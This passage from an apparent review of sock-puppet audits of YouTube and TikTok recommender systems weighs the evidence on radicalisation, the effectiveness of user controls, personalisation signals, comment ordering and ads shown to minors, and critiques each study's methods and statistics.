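These results don't directly contradict the puppet audits, because a puppet audit records what YouTube offers and browsing records show what people watch. If YouTube offered extremist videos and most people ignored them, only the puppet audit would detect the offers.

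Puppets' viewing histories are also unusual. In the sample that Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied, only about 1% of viewing histories consisted mainly of far-right news. A puppet that watches only far-right news therefore resembles very few real viewers, although those viewers may be the ones critics worry about most.

The rule for choosing the next video also affects what viewers see. Chandio and colleagues report that Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) simulated viewers who followed different rules. A viewer who always took the up-next video saw more and more niche content, while one who chose according to personal preferences saw less of it. Brown and colleagues had people, rather than bots, follow fixed viewing rules, and also found ideologically biased recommendations. This suggests that choosing videos without regard to preference explains some of the disagreement, even when a person does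 the choosing.

The date of a study may also matter. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed that this cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody can now recreate the old YouTube to check. But the change can't explain why audits from after 2019 still disagree.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues criticise both methods. Browsing records don't include the recommendations that people ignored, so they can't rule out that YouTube was offering more extreme videos than people chose. Puppet audits lack a baseline for what the viewer would have watched without recommendations. For example, if a puppet that follows every recommendation ends up with 30% far-right videos, but the viewer it imitates would have chosen 40% without recommendations, the recommender lowered that viewer's share of far-right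 videos.

### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi and colleagues supplied a baseline by combining puppets with real people's viewing histories. They used browsing records collected between October 2021 and December 2022 from a representative panel of 87,988 Americans, and extracted sequences of 120 videos that individual panelists had watched. They chose 125 of these sequences, 32 from viewers of centrist news and 93 from viewers of far-right news.

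Four bots, each logged in to a Google account, replayed the first 60 videos of a sequence. YouTube therefore received the same viewing history from all four. One bot, the control, then watched the person's next 60 videos. The others stopped following the person:

- One always took the up-next video.
- One picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

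The researchers repeated this up to three times for each sequence to allow for noise. They gave every video a partisanship score based on its channel, with zero at the centre and positive scores to the right, and calculated

preference = score of the control − score of the bot that follows recommendations

If the control's videos averaged 0.20 and the up-next bot's averaged 0.08, the difference would be 0.12. A positive difference means the person chose more right-wing videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

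The estimated difference was 0.029 for the up-next bot, 0.016 for the random sidebar bot and 0.047 for the homepage bot, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 in the scores. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and larger for those who watched more far-right news. An extra experiment on far-left viewers gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that recommendations had, if anything, a moderating effect.

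The design isolates the effect of letting the recommender make the next 60 choices for an account with a given history. The difference can't come from the bots' earlier viewing, because they had all watched the same videos. The comparison provides much stronger evidence than a puppet audit without a baseline, and it counts against the idea that passively following YouTube's recommendations in 2023 usually led to more extreme videos.

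But the control copies someone who was using YouTube with its recommendations in view, so the recommender may have suggested some of the videos that the calculation counts as preference. Suppose one of the 30 sidebar videos is extremist. The person always clicks on it, while a bot that picks at random opens it about once in 30 tries. The method would attribute nearly all of the difference to the person's taste, although YouTube recommended the video. The study shows that the average recommendation was more moderate than these viewers' choices, but not that they would have watched the same videos on a site without recommendations.

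The replayed histories were also incomplete, because the panel covered only desktop computers and missed anything people watched on their phones. The bots replayed several months of viewing in two or three days by shortening the videos and the pauses between them. And 60 videos are few compared with the years of viewing a real account may contain.

A second experiment gives some idea of how much those years might matter. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos copied from the histories of 44 people who watched a lot of far-right news, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate ones, regardless of how many videos the bot had watched before the switch. On the homepage, a few remained even after 90, and the change was slower for bots that had watched 120. If 90 extra videos have a measurable effect, years of viewing could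 have a larger one. YouTube does not disclose how quickly old viewing loses its influence, so we can't tell from the bots how long a real viewer's homepage would take to change.

### When the auditor's choices change the result

Chandio and colleagues tested how much an audit's findings depend on how researchers build and run the puppets. They varied one choice at a time and had pairs of puppets move through the recommendations in step. They measured the noise floor and subtracted it from the differences they found. The table gives each choice's effect on the recommended videos' average view count.

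| What the researchers changed | Effect, in millions of views | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 training videos, with a popular seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| All 32 training videos, with a niche seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| The seed, after popular training videos | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| The seed, after niche training videos | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Logged-in account or browser cookies | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
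| Watching all or half of each video | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Recording after the seed or ten levels down | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |

A single seed video generally had more effect than the 32 videos before it, which Chandio and colleagues call a recency bias. But they used only one niche seed and one popular seed. An earlier version of the paper, *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2023), identifies the niche seed as a political video about illegal immigration and the popular seed as a video about "Slapgate", Will Smith's slap at the Oscars. The seeds differed in subject as well as popularity, so either difference could have produced the effect.

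Recency may also be the wrong explanation, because YouTube may choose the sidebar mainly to match the video it appears beside, whatever the account watched earlier. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, allowed for this by recording the sidebar next to the same video before and after training. Watching 40 videos on a topic significantly increased that topic's share of the homepage for all four topics tested, but its share of the sidebar for only two. This suggests that the homepage depends more on history than the sidebar does, and that the sidebar depends more on the current video. That would explain why the length of a far-right history made no difference to the sidebar in the counterfactual experiment.

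Depth had the largest effect on the recommendations. Those beside the seed video averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth level averaged 6.0 million and came from a narrower range of channels. An auditor who stops after one video might therefore report that YouTube favours popular content, while one who continues for ten might report a drift towards niche content.

The negative results are less certain. Chandio and colleagues concluded that a browser with cookies was as good as a logged-in account, which saves auditors a great deal of money. But the interval for that comparison runs from −0.90 to 0.99, which includes an effect as large as replacing all 32 training videos with the popular seed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used logged-in accounts because, in their own tests, recommendations matched an account's viewing history differently when it was logged out.

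Chandio and colleagues use their findings to explain why one earlier audit concluded that YouTube's algorithm leaned left and another that it leaned right. The two audits differed in how they maintained accounts, how much of each video they watched and which seeds they used. The seeds are the most likely of these causes, because in Chandio and colleagues' experiments neither watching less of each video nor replacing accounts with cookies had a significant effect.

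Many auditors also delete an account's history so they can reuse it. Chandio and colleagues found that this changed the recommendations significantly, but they didn't compare the cleared account with a new one, and they note that Google might still hold data about it. In a small check using five videos on each of a few topics, Srba and colleagues found no trace of the videos after a reset. This supports using resets in short tests, but it doesn't establish that Google has deleted all its data about the account.

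### Which buttons remove unwanted videos

YouTube lets users say that they are tired of a topic. In August 2022, Liu and colleagues tested how well this works with 140 puppet accounts, 139 of which finished. Each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), criticism of religion, left-wing politics or right-wing politics. The topic made up 2% to 11% of the homepage before the videos and 20% to 37% afterwards. Because its share never reached half, Liu and colleagues prefer the word "stain" to "bubble".

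Most of the alt-right videos recommended to alt-right puppets came from channels they had already watched. Only 5% of their homepage recommendations were alt-right videos from new channels, and none of their sidebar recommendations were. For left-wing puppets, 26% of homepage recommendations were left-wing videos from new channels. So YouTube introduced puppets to new political channels, but much less often to alt-right ones.

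Each puppet then repeated one action 40 times.

| Action | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Clicking "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% |
| Deleting a watched video from the history | −77% |
| Clicking "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Disliking a watched video | −45% |
| Watching a neutral news video | −38% |
| Disliking a recommended video | −30% |
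| Only reloading the homepage | +32% |

The last row is the control. Without it, a reader might assume the topic would have faded by itself. None of the actions significantly changed the sidebar.

Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" significantly reduced the stain for all four topics, but each combination of action and topic had just five puppets. With five, an exact one-sided version of Liu and colleagues' test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if all five homepages improve, which has a 1-in-32 probability by chance. Disliking watched videos cut the alt-right share from 20% to 4%, yet the reduction was not statistically significant. The ranking of the weaker actions could easily change in a larger study.

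Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. About 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. People who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective than "Not interested" (4.1 versus 3.4 out of 5). The tests with puppet accounts showed the opposite.

The results of an experiment by Ricks and McCrosky (2022) for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, were consistent with those from real viewers. Volunteers installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension activated one of YouTube's own controls at random. Of these controls, "Don't recommend channel" led to the recommendations least similar to the rejected video.

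The studies may disagree because they define success differently. In the puppet study, "Don't recommend channel" removed nearly all of the blocked channels' videos from recommendations, but other channels on the same topic still appeared. That would satisfy a viewer who dislikes one channel but not one who wants to avoid the topic.

### Children's videos in Kyrgyzstan

Before their audit, Escher and colleagues did fieldwork with families in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, where they saw children watch 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian. Parents blamed YouTube for their children's preference for Russian over Kyrgyz. But most of the popular children's searches in the country were also in Russian, so the children's own choices could explain what they watched. The audit tested what YouTube would recommend to a child who preferred Kyrgyz.

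The team first opened the homepage with 232 new puppets in Bishkek and another 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. In Bishkek, Kyrgyz and Russian videos appeared about equally often. The proportions in Kochkor were not significantly different, so YouTube did not seem to adapt its recommendations to the local language.

Other puppets watched ten videos for children or for adults, in Kyrgyz or in Russian, and then took eight random steps through the site. Three of the four groups kept receiving mostly videos in their starting language. For the group that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos, Kyrgyz was the most common language at the first step, but by the eighth, English videos and videos without words were each more common than Kyrgyz ones.

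Escher and colleagues conclude that YouTube steers children away from Kyrgyz even when they show a clear preference for it. But the puppets showed that preference only during training and then clicked at random, so a child who kept choosing Kyrgyz videos might have kept receiving them. Random clicking can't be the whole explanation, because the puppets trained on Kyrgyz videos for adults also clicked at random and still received mostly Kyrgyz videos. The recommender evidently treated the two kinds of video differently. Escher and colleagues suggest that the number of videos in each language or their popularity might be the reason, but they did not test either.

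Another test simulated a family sharing a device. A puppet watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, paused for five minutes, and then watched ten for children. It received more Kyrgyz recommendations at every step than a puppet that had watched only the children's videos, even when the children's videos were in Russian. The shared device had a history twice as long, so a puppet with 20 children's videos would have been a better control. But the result makes it likely that a parent's viewing affects what a child sees on the same device.

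Most puppets represent one person with one device. A family's television may hold the viewing history of four people, and YouTube does not disclose whether or how it tells them apart. Escher and colleagues tested a single browser, so it is unknown whether YouTube also connects separate phones and computers in the same home.

### Surveys and activity outside YouTube

YouTube also surveys some viewers about the videos they have watched. In a statement that Escher and colleagues quote, the company lists user surveys among its "important signals", along with clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes, but doesn't say there how much the surveys count. The puppets in these audits watched, searched and clicked, but did not answer surveys. A puppet might watch two videos for equally long, although most people would call one of them a waste of time. YouTube could recommend that video less to someone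 who had said so, and an audit based on watching alone would not detect the difference.

Activity on other Google services is even harder to imitate. A person's Google account may contain years of searches, while a typical puppet account contains none. If YouTube uses those searches, two people with identical viewing histories could receive different recommendations, and auditors could not find out why by replaying the videos on puppet accounts.

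*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) describes a way to test part of this. Each puppet watches a sports video on YouTube, visits 20 news articles on other sites, all from one political or misinformation category, and returns to YouTube's homepage. The researchers compare the homepage's recommendations before and after the article visits. The puppets are not logged in to Google, so the test can reveal tracking through the browser but not the use of searches or emails stored in an account.

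Mozilla's extension dealt with these inputs without having to identify them. The volunteers used their own accounts, which reflected years of viewing, shared devices and other Google activity. Because the extension chose the button at random, none of this could systematically favour one button over another. However, the researchers did not control what else the volunteers did. As Liu and colleagues point out, volunteers could still watch videos similar to the ones they had rejected, or also press YouTube's own buttons.

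## TikTok: an audit repeated three years later

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, plays one video after another, so an auditor doesn't have to choose which recommendation a puppet clicks on, as a YouTube auditor does. Users watch each video or swipe past it, and they can also like it or follow its creator. In the summer of 2021, two researchers measured which of these actions changed the feed most. Another team repeated their audit in early 2025 and got a different ranking. TikTok may have changed in between, but the second team also measured the feeds differently, and TikTok may never have registered some of the tested actions.

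### Follows, likes and watching in 2021

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, tested TikTok's website with pairs of accounts. Both accounts in a pair scrolled through the same number of posts, usually about 90, twice a day for about 20 sessions. One account did something extra, such as liking certain posts, while the other only scrolled.

In 11 pairs, neither account did anything extra, yet their feeds still differed in 66–70% of posts, a very high noise floor. Boeker and Urman therefore compared how quickly the feeds in each pair diverged, using the slope of a straight line fitted to the share of posts that differed.

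| What one account did | Average slope, sessions of about 90 posts | Average slope, all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.42% | 0.59% |
| Followed creators | 2.03% | 1.59% |
| Liked posts | 0.82% | 0.92% |
| Watched some posts for longer or shorter | 0.75% | 0.98% |

Following creators had the clearest effect, although the accounts followed only one randomly chosen creator every other session. The effect went beyond showing more from the followed creators. In one pair, the active account did not follow three of the four creators who appeared most often in its feed.

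The other two actions, liking and watching, are too close to rank. Boeker and Urman put likes second in their abstract and watching second in their results, and their table supports either order, depending on the column. In longer sessions of about 150 posts, pairs in which one account liked posts diverged slightly more slowly than pairs in which neither account did anything (0.88% against 1.01%).

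The slopes also depend on a correction for sharp drops in the difference between feeds, which occurred around most weekends, even in the control pairs. Boeker and Urman believed that TikTok was releasing new software at those times, and adjusted the data to remove the drops before fitting the lines. They may have been right about the cause, but an outsider can't check it.

They also tested location and language. Accounts in the United States had more posts in common with each other than with accounts in Canada or Germany, and the language setting had less effect than location.

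The ranking matters to users because they can withdraw a like or unfollow a creator, but they can't undo watching a video. If watching has a strong effect, someone who lingers on a disturbing video may be shown more like it without asking.

### A test that failed in Finland

*Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, had already tried to repeat another TikTok audit. In July 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a test account that lingered on videos with tags such as "sad" and "depression". After 36 minutes, 93% of the videos it received were about depression. The thesis copied this test as closely as possible and found little or no personalisation, including for accounts with other interests.

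Aarne thought that TikTok had probably changed its recommender in response to the newspaper. In December 2021 the company announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the newspaper had not published full details of its experiments, and the country and the software also differed. In 2025 other auditors again found strong personalisation on TikTok, so Aarne's result is not a good guide to the platform today.

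### Nine person-months

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava repeated the 2021 audit. They report in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) that the work took about nine person-months over five months. They also drew on *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere and colleagues, 2024), an audit that combined sock puppets with data donated by real users. That audit estimated that TikTok chose 30–50% of videos to match a user's interests, and it ranked actions in much the same order as Boeker and Urman had.

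Much of the effort went into problems unrelated to recommendations. Boeker and Urman had published their code, but the description of its database was missing, so the Bratislava team had to reconstruct it. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long accounts should watch a video in some of the tests. One of the interests in the 2021 audit was that summer's European football championship, which TikTok was unlikely to recommend in 2025. About one recommended item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four was an ad, far more than in the earlier audits. TikTok also changed its page code several times during the study, and the team had to adapt its software each time.

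In January and February 2025 the team ran a redesigned version, again through the website. Each test used two new accounts at the same time, a control account and an active one. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in a session and had four sessions, about a day apart. The control accounts searched for nothing and liked nothing, and were always in the United States. The active accounts differed from them in one of these ways:

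- **Location:** the account was in Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine.
- **Watch time:** the account spent longer on 25 random videos per session, or on videos with hashtags about films, food, games, pets, comedy or relationships.
- **Likes:** the account liked ten random videos per session, every video with one of those hashtags, or every video by one of TikTok's 30 most popular creators.
- **Follows:** the account followed five or ten random creators per session.

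In one further test the two accounts behaved identically. The team ran four of the 17 tests twice and the rest once.

The redesign corrected what Mosnar and colleagues considered a mistake in the earlier work. Some of the earlier accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for a smaller share of their length than other videos, which TikTok could have treated as a sign of dislike.

These changes were sensible, but they make the comparison with 2021 harder to interpret. The hashtags, watch times, session lengths and similarity measures all changed along with the date, so a different result doesn't establish that TikTok's algorithm changed.

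KInIT has since tried to make its audits easier to repeat. According to its *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), KInIT's researchers first write a scenario that names no platform, date or particular videos, and then adapt it to TikTok or YouTube Shorts. They use an AI model to identify which videos match an account's interests, so an audit no longer depends on a list of hashtags that may go out of date. However, it does depend on the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time another team tries to repeat the audit.

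### What 10% and 35% measure

Mosnar and colleagues found that the feeds of two identically behaving accounts were on average 10% similar. They compared this with 35% in the 2021 audit and concluded that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse.

The 35% is the share of posts that appeared in both feeds, whereas the 10% is the Jaccard index of two videos' hashtags, averaged over every possible pair with one video from each feed.

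Suppose two accounts receive the same five videos, on five unrelated subjects with no hashtags in common. The feeds share 100% of their posts. But comparing each video in one feed with each video in the other gives 25 pairs, and only the five that match a video with itself share any hashtags. The average hashtag overlap across all pairs is 5/25, or 20%. For two identical feeds of 250 such videos, it would be 0.4%.

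A better benchmark is the similarity between videos within one account's feed, which was about 20% on the hashtag measure. Even two identical feeds would therefore have scored only about 20%. The two accounts' feeds scored 10%, so they differed, but this doesn't show that they differed more than in 2021. Mosnar and colleagues published their data, so someone could count the identical posts and compare the two years properly.

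Their other figures for control accounts are inconsistent. Across all tests with the same setup, the control accounts' feeds were 11% similar on average, with a range of 2% to 28%. In the section on location, however, the similarity is 25–38%. Those accounts were also in the United States and watched every video in full, so nearly all of their results should fall within the first range. The paper does not explain the difference.

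Feeds from different countries were about ten times less similar than those of the control accounts, which were 25–38% similar. That would put them at roughly 3%, which is a very large drop but still within the 2–28% range for accounts that behaved identically. The team also tried a more lenient measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared a hashtag or if a hashtag in one contained a hashtag in the other, as "cutecat" contains "cat". On this measure, the control accounts were 80–90% similar and most accounts in different countries about 65%. Location very probably affects the feed, as it did in 2021, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure.

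### Does watching matter most?

To compare the actions, Mosnar and colleagues used the lenient measure to calculate how the similarity between the two feeds changed from the first 125 videos to the last 125. If an action personalises the feed, the active account's videos should become less like the control's.

Similarity fell by 2.06 percentage points when the active account watched random videos for longer, and by 1.35 points when it chose those videos by hashtag. When the account liked videos or followed creators, similarity stayed about the same or rose. The team concluded that watching was now the strongest signal. It ranked following second because accounts that followed creators had feeds whose videos had become less alike.

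Falls of one or two points are weak evidence for a ranking. The largest change in the same table is a rise of about nine points for accounts that liked random videos, and it comes from a single pair. It would be strange if liking random videos made two feeds much more alike, so the rise may be noise. If a pair of feeds can move nine points by chance, a fall of two points could also be noise, even as an average over several pairs. The table includes the change within the control accounts' own feeds, which was less than half a point, but the right noise floor would have been how far two control accounts drifted apart from each other, which the table omits.

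Mosnar and colleagues also measured popularity, because a personalised feed should contain more niche videos with fewer views. The table shows the change in average views between the first and last 125 videos.

| What the active account did | Control account | Active account |
|---|---|---|
| Liked random videos or followed random creators | −18% | −67% |
| Liked videos by chosen hashtags or creators | −66% | −64% |
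| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
| Watched videos with chosen hashtags for longer | −64% | −70% |

The control accounts in the first two rows did the same thing, but their results differ by 48 points. Random likes and follows had by far the largest apparent effect by this measure, but it was 49 points, so it could also be noise. Watching random videos for longer made the feed less niche than the control's.

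On a third measure, the share of videos with one of the chosen hashtags, watching produced the higher share at first, but liking later overtook it. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that after a like, TikTok first shows videos on other subjects and then, after about 1,000 videos, concentrates on the subject the user liked. But each account was shown only 1,000 videos, in four sessions of 250, so it is unclear how they observed what happened afterwards.

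They acknowledge that changing the measure can change the findings completely. The ranking of watching above following is best treated as unproven.

Their result on watch time might also mean that TikTok responds to how long someone watches a video relative to others, rather than to the total time. Watching each chosen video four times had a strong effect, while watching it twice, or watching half of it, had little. But the accounts that watched half of each chosen video watched a quarter of each of the others, and the accounts that watched the chosen videos two or four times watched the others once. The ratio was therefore two to one in both weak cases and four to one in the strong case.

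### The missing likes and follows

After the audit, the team requested the data TikTok held on the test accounts, as European privacy law allows. The watch history matched the team's own records almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts.

The team found the same gap in ordinary accounts used only through the website, so TikTok had not singled out the test accounts. Likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. Following someone through the website did not seem to work even for ordinary accounts.

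The recommender may therefore never have received many of the likes and follows. If so, the audit compared watching, which TikTok registered, with two actions that it mostly didn't, and watching would come first. In the 2021 audit, which also used the website, following had an effect well above the noise, so TikTok probably registered follows then. A fault on the website could have reversed the ranking even if the recommender still weighed follows the same way.

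TikTok's recommender could still have used the likes and follows missing from the records, because the data a company returns on request may not include everything its recommender uses. Mosnar and colleagues say only that the recommender may not have taken these actions into account. A direct test would be to make the same likes and follows on the website and in the app, where TikTok does record them, and compare the results.

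The check is useful for any audit that depends on simulated behaviour. An auditor's software can confirm that an account clicked a button, but not that the platform registered the click. In this audit, the check uncovered a problem that adding more accounts would not have revealed, because they would all have used the same website.

### Banned accounts

TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit. The team later found that TikTok had banned 15 more, mostly in tests that involved only watching. The 17 tests and their repeats required 42 accounts, so the total banned was nearly half that number. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the team had to drop the country from the audit.

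Bans left some of the data incomplete. For example, TikTok flagged the German account as suspicious, and it did not finish its four sessions. It was also the only foreign account whose hashtags resembled those of the American controls. Mosnar and colleagues suggest its smaller number of videos may explain the resemblance.

TikTok might also recommend different videos to an account it suspects of being automated, even before banning it. Because the later bans fell mostly on accounts that only watched, this suspicion could confound the comparison between watching and the other actions.

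The team suspected that a fault in its own setup had contributed to the bans. Some of the servers it had rented to place accounts in particular countries were elsewhere. This is also a problem for the location tests, because an account assigned to one country may have appeared to TikTok to be in another.

### Cooking videos and conspiracy theories

Researchers at KInIT then ran a larger audit of political and other divisive subjects, reported in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026). They used 68 accounts, all in the United States, and collected more than 80,000 different videos. They ran 64 of the accounts in September 2025 and the other four in January 2026, and TikTok banned none of them.

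The subjects were the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. Each account searched for its subject and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that took its assigned side. After a day's break, it spent up to an hour a day on the For You page, usually for 15 days. An AI model, GPT-4.1, selected which videos the account would watch and which it would skip, based on each video's description and audio transcript.

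Half of the 64 accounts began with 25 cooking videos and 25 on their divisive subject. Cooking videos soon dominated their feeds, and only the US politics accounts received more than a handful of videos on their divisive subject. Another 25 videos on that subject three days in made almost no difference.

The other half started with only the divisive subject, but still watched and liked any cooking videos that appeared. The table shows how many videos on each subject its eight accounts received in 15 days.

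| Subject | Videos received by eight accounts |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Political videos soon made up 60–80% of the feed and stayed at about that level. For the other three subjects, cooking gradually took over.

Pecher and colleagues describe this as a neutralising effect and see signs that TikTok suppresses subjects prone to misinformation. They note that the most popular vaccine hashtags are about as widely used as the political ones, so popularity alone can't explain the difference. But the accounts responded to cooking videos as strongly as to videos on their assigned subject. Each cooking video an account liked gave TikTok a reason to show more, while an account that was shown almost no climate videos had few chances to respond to them. Repeating the test with accounts that skip cooking videos would show whether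 climate videos still disappear when cooking isn't competing with them.

The vaccine and climate accounts also watched only videos on their assigned side. The accounts that began with anti-vaccine videos received an average of two videos about vaccines in 15 days, far too few to tell whether TikTok favours one side.

There was enough data on US politics. Accounts that began on one side mostly continued to receive videos from that side. The four accounts from January 2026 responded to both sides equally but received many more left-leaning videos than right-leaning ones. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 in nine days. Pecher and colleagues note that events in the United States may explain this tilt, since a wave of criticism of the government would increase the supply of left-leaning videos. Audits from the 2024 election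 had found a tilt towards the right.

These accounts also used TikTok's website. If the site was still failing to register likes, their feeds mainly reflected what they had searched for and watched.

### Copies of the same account

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok's mobile app instead of its website. The app accounts for about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic. They also found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts. An auditor can then have several copies respond differently and compare what they receive, which comes close to rerunning the algorithm with one input changed.

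They first checked that the copying worked. One account watched cooking videos, and the team copied its history to four others. In the next 200 videos that TikTok had queued for each account, the copies and the original had similar shares of cooking videos, well above those of three accounts with no history.

In March 2025 the team trained one account each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each account watched 25 videos from a search, then scrolled through 200 on the For You page and watched only those on its subject. The cooking and betting accounts each received 89 videos on their subject, and the fitness account received 76. Accounts that skipped everything received 17 videos about cooking and three each about fitness and betting.

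The researchers then tested how a user could get rid of these videos. In a first experiment on cooking, two copies kept watching, two skipped every video, and two watched the cooking videos but then marked them "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history.

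The team then ran the comparison five times for each subject. In 10 of the 15 runs, the button reduced the unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did. In the other five there was no significant difference.

Finally, some of the copies went back to watching videos on the old subject. The researchers counted a relapse when such a copy received significantly more of these videos than a copy that kept rejecting them.

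| Subject | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues take this as a sign that users may struggle to leave a subject behind. But a recommender with no memory of the old interest would also show more cooking videos to someone who had started watching them. To test for such a memory, the team would have needed a new account that began watching cooking videos at the same point, but its comparison accounts skipped every video.

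The number of relapses is also uncertain, because the statistical test treated each of the 200 videos in a feed as an independent observation. Tschantz and colleagues had shown with Google's ads that this assumption can produce many false positives. All five runs on a subject started from copies of one account's history, so they don't show how much results would vary between people with different histories.

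The large difference between "Not Interested" and continued watching is more convincing. It agrees with the YouTube audit in which a similar button removed most unwanted recommendations from the homepage. On TikTok, though, users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video to find the button.

### The order of the comments

Two people who watch the same TikTok video may see its comments in different orders. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) tested whether the order depends on the viewer's politics.

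They first had to give their accounts a political leaning. In a pilot, accounts that watched many election videos from one side did not get noticeably political feeds. Accounts that instead searched for well-known partisan channels, such as Fox News or MSNBC, and then watched their videos did. This is a reason to doubt that watching is always the strongest signal, and neither the 2021 audit nor its repeat had tested searching. The pilot doesn't directly contradict the repeat, since the repeat's accounts watched some videos for longer than others, and that contrast may have given TikTok more information than steady viewing did.

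Seventeen of the 20 trained accounts, nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning, passed a check of their feeds. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning, and the right-leaning accounts showed a similar pattern in reverse. The researchers used these 17 accounts and five untrained ones to open 65 videos about the 2024 US election, all from politically neutral channels, and recorded the comments.

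Yan and Wu then needed to know whether accounts on opposite sides differed more than accounts on the same side. They ranked all the pairs of accounts from most to least alike and calculated

R = (r_B − r_W) / (N(N − 1)/4)

where r_B is the average rank of pairs from different groups, r_W is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and N is the number of accounts. With two accounts on each side there are six pairs. If the two same-side pairs are the most alike, their ranks are 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. The other four pairs have an average rank of 4.5. The difference is 3, and N(N − 1)/4 is also 3, so R is 1. If politics makes no difference, R is close to 0. The noise floor is therefore part of the calculation.

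All the accounts saw nearly the same top ten comments, but not always in the same order. R was close to 0 for most videos but above 0.25 for more than a quarter. The 14 videos with the strongest effects all had p-values below 0.01. Among 65 videos, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result, so TikTok very probably personalises the order of some comment sections.

It is less clear that people see more comments from their own side. Only five of the 14 videos had enough comments from both sides to test this. On some of those five, right-leaning comments appeared higher for right-leaning accounts, while left-leaning comments followed no consistent pattern. Yan and Wu tested ten positions on each video for both kinds of comment, 100 tests in all. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would be significant by chance, and Yan and Wu describe only about seven significant results. They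 present this part as exploratory.

### Ads and promotions for teenagers

In December 2025 KInIT tested whether TikTok targets advertising at minors, since EU law bans platforms from showing them ads based on profiling. *The DSA's Blind Spot* describes the audit, which used three pairs of accounts, one pair each for beauty, fitness and gaming. In each pair, one account was registered as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21, with the same gender and interest. All were in Germany and used the website for an hour a day for ten days. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its feeds filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which their software could not classify reliably.

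The six remaining accounts received 7,095 videos, of which an AI model classified 1,346 as advertising. Some were formal ads, which companies pay TikTok to show. Others were promotions by creators or brands that did not pay TikTok to distribute them, and most of these had no label. In a sample of 113 videos, human reviewers agreed with the model's classification about 90% of the time.

The three minors received 28 formal ads between them, and the adults received 515. The researchers found no consistent sign that TikTok matched the minors' formal ads to their interests, and concluded that it was complying with the law. But 28 ads are too few to rule out targeting. The young gaming fan received only seven, three of them about gaming.

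The promotions closely matched the accounts' interests. The table compares each account with the others in its age group, which had different interests.

| Account | Promotions on its own interest | Promotions on that subject shown to others | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 92% | 6% | 86 |
| Beauty, adult | 64% | 4% | 60 |
| Fitness, minor | 89% | 5% | 84 |
| Fitness, adult | 92% | 25% | 67 |
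| Gaming, minor | 93% | 0% | 93 |
| Gaming, adult | 88% | 1% | 87 |

According to the paper's abstract, this profiling was five to eight times stronger than for adults' formal ads, but that figure compares both minors with adults and promotions with formal ads. For promotions alone, the effect was 1.1 to 1.4 times as large for minors as for adults. The audit used only one account for each age and interest, so even that difference may reflect the particular accounts rather than age.

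The contrast between promotions and formal ads is much larger, and it appears among adults too. This may be because TikTok recommends beauty videos to people who like them, and many of those videos promote a product. An auditor could test whether TikTok targets promotions in particular by checking whether they match an account's interests more closely than ordinary videos in the same feed do. If they match equally well, TikTok may not be using the fact that a video is a promotion, though the teenager would still receive the same promotions.

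## X: AI agents that hold behaviour fixed while profiles vary

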